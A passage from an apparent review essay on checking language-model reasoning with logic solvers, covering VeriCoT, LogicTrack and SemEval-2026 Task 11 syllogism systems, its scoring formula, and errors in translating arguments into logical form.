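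Outside logic problems, most steps rely on unstated premises. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to supply them. If the solver can't prove a step, the model looks for a premise, from the source text or common sense, that would make the step valid. Another model call then judges whether the premise is acceptable.

On ProofWriter, a set of logic problems, this raised the share of chains that passed from 3.3% to 45.2%. Many of the added premises came from the problem itself, so the increase isn't all due to outside assumptions. Of the chains that passed, 94.1% had the right answer, compared with 75.8% of all chains. These figures imply that about 61% of the chains that failed also had the right answer, so a failed check is poor evidence that an answer is wrong.

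In one example, Feng and colleagues confuse an unproved step with a false one. Charlie was born in 2005. The method adds the premise that nobody's age is more than the current year minus their birth year, so Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. Feng and colleagues claim that the step "Charlie is at most 15" would contradict the added premise. But someone who is at most 18 might also be at most 15, so a solver with only these premises should report that the step is unproved.

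Solver-based methods also differ in how they combine verdicts. Ling and colleagues require every step to pass, which is the right rule for proof but makes correct long chains more likely to be rejected. A checker that wrongly rejected 5% of good steps, independently of one another, would reject about 40% of flawless ten-step chains.

*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more lenient rule. A solver checks each step while the model is still writing, and the model goes back and tries again if the score is too low. Part of the score depends on whether the step's assumptions are acceptable, and part on whether the solver can prove the step. A step that the solver can neither prove nor refute gets partial credit, because it may be too hard for the solver. If the two parts counted equally and partial credit were a half, such a step would score 0.75 when its assumptions were acceptable.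 A chain needs a high enough score on each step and on average, so depending on the thresholds, it could pass with several unproved steps.

Canoğlu and Qara use the solver to correct answers. A model writes a proof and labels the hypothesis true, false or uncertain. The solver checks each step against the premises it cites and discards the steps it can't prove. If the model's answer was "uncertain", the solver tries to prove the hypothesis or its opposite from the premises and the remaining steps.

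In tests on five models, this changed 326 wrong answers to right ones and 19 right answers to wrong ones. On the hard problems in the ProverQA dataset, it raised average accuracy from 65.0% to 78.8%. The models had often found useful steps but stopped before reaching the conclusion.

However, the method never changes a "true" or "false" answer, even if every step fails. If a model mistook strong support for proof and answered "true", the method would leave that mistake uncorrected. Canoğlu and Qara also warn that a proved step may not reflect the model's internal reasoning, so their method can't show what produced the answer.

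### A competition on syllogisms

SemEval, a yearly series of competitions for language-processing systems, tested many such methods in 2026. Its Task 11 asked systems to judge whether syllogisms were valid, whatever their content. In one example, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals, and the conclusion is that every canine is a mammal. The conclusion is true, but the argument is invalid. Other parts of the competition added irrelevant premises or used up to 12 languages.

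The score rewards accuracy and penalises the content effect, both in percentage points:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect)).

The content effect here is the average of two gaps in accuracy, one between plausible and implausible arguments and one between valid and invalid arguments. A system that accepts too many arguments of every kind will therefore seem to have a content effect, as it would under Valentino and colleagues' earlier measure.

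Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on syllogisms in which placeholders replaced some of the real words. It reached an accuracy of 96.34% and a content effect of 2.15, so its score was

96.34 / (1 + ln 3.15) ≈ 96.34 / 2.147 ≈ 44.86.

A perfect system would score 100, but the formula lowers the score sharply for even rare mistakes, so a large gap in scores can reflect a small difference in accuracy. Li and colleagues also report a model that made one mistake in the 191 test syllogisms, an accuracy of 99.48%, and scored 57.68.

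Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, show that chance alone can produce a content effect. With about 48 syllogisms in each group, a few random mistakes will rarely be split evenly between groups. They calculate that an unbiased system with 98% accuracy would have an expected content effect of about 2.3, which would give it a score of about 45. Only four submissions to the main English task had a content effect significantly different from that of an unbiased system. The ranking therefore mostly separates perfect systems from nearly perfect ones and reveals little about which are more biased.

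Several systems scored 100. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, extracted the form of each syllogism and looked it up in a table. This works because a syllogism has only 256 possible forms. Each of its three statements is one of four types ("all", "no", "some" or "some … not"), and the groups they mention can be arranged in four ways, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 combinations. Of these, 24 are valid if every group has at least one member.

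Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each argument in a standard form, then used a lookup to judge it, and also scored 100. When Gemini judged the arguments without the lookup, its accuracy was 98.43% but its score was only 45.74.

Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, also scored 100 without the table, by training a small classifier on thousands of examples generated from the 256 forms. With so few forms, a model can learn which ones are valid without learning any general method for finding counterexamples.

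Logical notation alone did not help. In *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues (2026) trained a small Google model on the syllogisms in ordinary English, and it judged 90.05% of them correctly. When they trained it on formulas instead, its accuracy was 61.25%, with a content effect of 31.25. In Kartáč and colleagues' system, a small Qwen model translated the arguments into formulas and a solver judged them with 95.83% accuracy on the practice data. When a language model judged the formulas instead, accuracy fell to 79.22%.

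### When the translation is wrong

*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* had five classifiers, built from three language models and several prompts, vote on each syllogism, and used a solver's answer only when the vote split three to two. In tests, this happened on 76 of the 960 training syllogisms. The solver's answer differed from the majority's in 30 of those cases and was correct in 19 of them. Accuracy rose from 93.4% to 94.3%, and the score from 39.12 to 41.88.

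On its own, the solver was right 74.7% of the time. It correctly rejected 97.6% of the invalid syllogisms but accepted only 52.2% of the valid ones. The solver's logic was sound, but a language model had sometimes extracted the wrong logical form from the text. For example, "there are no humans that are not made of glass" means that all humans are made of glass, but the extraction turned it into "no humans are made of glass". A random error like this usually makes a valid argument invalid but seldom makes an invalid one valid. In all 11 cases where the solver wrongly overruled the majority, it rejected a valid syllogism.

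The solver's measured content effect was 26.28, although it accepted valid arguments at similar rates whether their conclusions were believable (50.5%) or unbelievable (53.9%). The measure reflected the solver's tendency to reject valid arguments.

Sometimes nobody can be sure which translation is right. In one of Kartáč and colleagues' examples, the first premise is "It is not true that any flower is a plant", the second is that all roses are flowers, and the conclusion is that some roses are not plants. If the first premise means that no flowers are plants, the argument is valid as long as there are roses. If it means that not every flower is a plant, the argument is invalid, because the roses might all be among the flowers that are plants. The competition used the first reading, and their system used the second. They attribute six of the system's ten errors on the test set to ambiguities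 of this kind and four to clear mistakes by the system.

*SymDiag* (2026) compares two translations of each step to look for bad translations. If they differ, the problem may lie in the translation rather than the reasoning. Matching translations can still share a mistake. Ansari and Liza checked 50 translated steps that had passed their solver and found that 46 were faithful to the original.

A translation can also change an argument without changing the verdict. Muhamad and colleagues illustrate their method with this argument: some housecats enjoy chasing mice, and any animal that enjoys chasing mice is a feline, so all cats are animals. The standard form they print for it means that all felines are animals and all cats are animals, so all cats are felines. Both arguments are invalid, so looking up the second still gives the right verdict on the first. The change may just be a slip in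 the paper, but an accuracy score would not show it either way.

### What a solver can't judge

Ordinary arguments aren't limited to 256 forms, as syllogisms are, and many use words that the competition left out. First-order logic, which most of these formulas use, has symbols for "all" and "some" but none for "most". If a translator wrote "all patients with this rash" for "most patients with this rash", an argument that only strongly supports its conclusion would look like a proof, and the solver would classify it as valid. Syllogisms with only "all", "some" and "no" can't show how often translators make this mistake.

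A translator can also add a missing premise. Kartáč and colleagues discuss this argument: every ocean is a body of water, every sea is part of an ocean, so all seas are bodies of water. The competition labels it invalid because being part of an ocean isn't the same as being an ocean. Their system classified it as valid in first-order logic. To get that result, a translation has to treat "part of an ocean" as "an ocean" or add a premise that makes the conclusion follow.

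Methods that supply premises openly have a similar weakness. Given only Lund's statement that the footbridge is safe, a model could add the premise that structural engineers are always right about bridges, and the solver would then pass the step. Feng and colleagues' second check might reject that premise, but a language model makes the decision, and even people disagree about which premises a reader may supply. Their method does list the premises it adds, so a reader can object to them, whereas a premise hidden inside a translation is much harder to notice.

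The datasets can make this worse. Hu and colleagues' test problems include some based on SNLI, which labels some inferences as entailment when they are only likely, such as inferring a baseball game from a boy with a bat. A solver can match those labels only if the model adds an assumption that makes the conclusion follow. A method that learned to add such assumptions would score higher by making likely inferences look like proofs.

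A solver's failure to prove a step doesn't show how well the premises support it. Suppose Ben is one of 100 patients on a ward. A solver can neither prove nor refute that he has dax fever, whether 99 of the patients have it or only 2 do. Hu and colleagues give every such step the same partial credit, so the conclusion that Ben has dax fever would get the same score in both cases, although it is almost certainly right in the first case and almost certainly wrong in the second.
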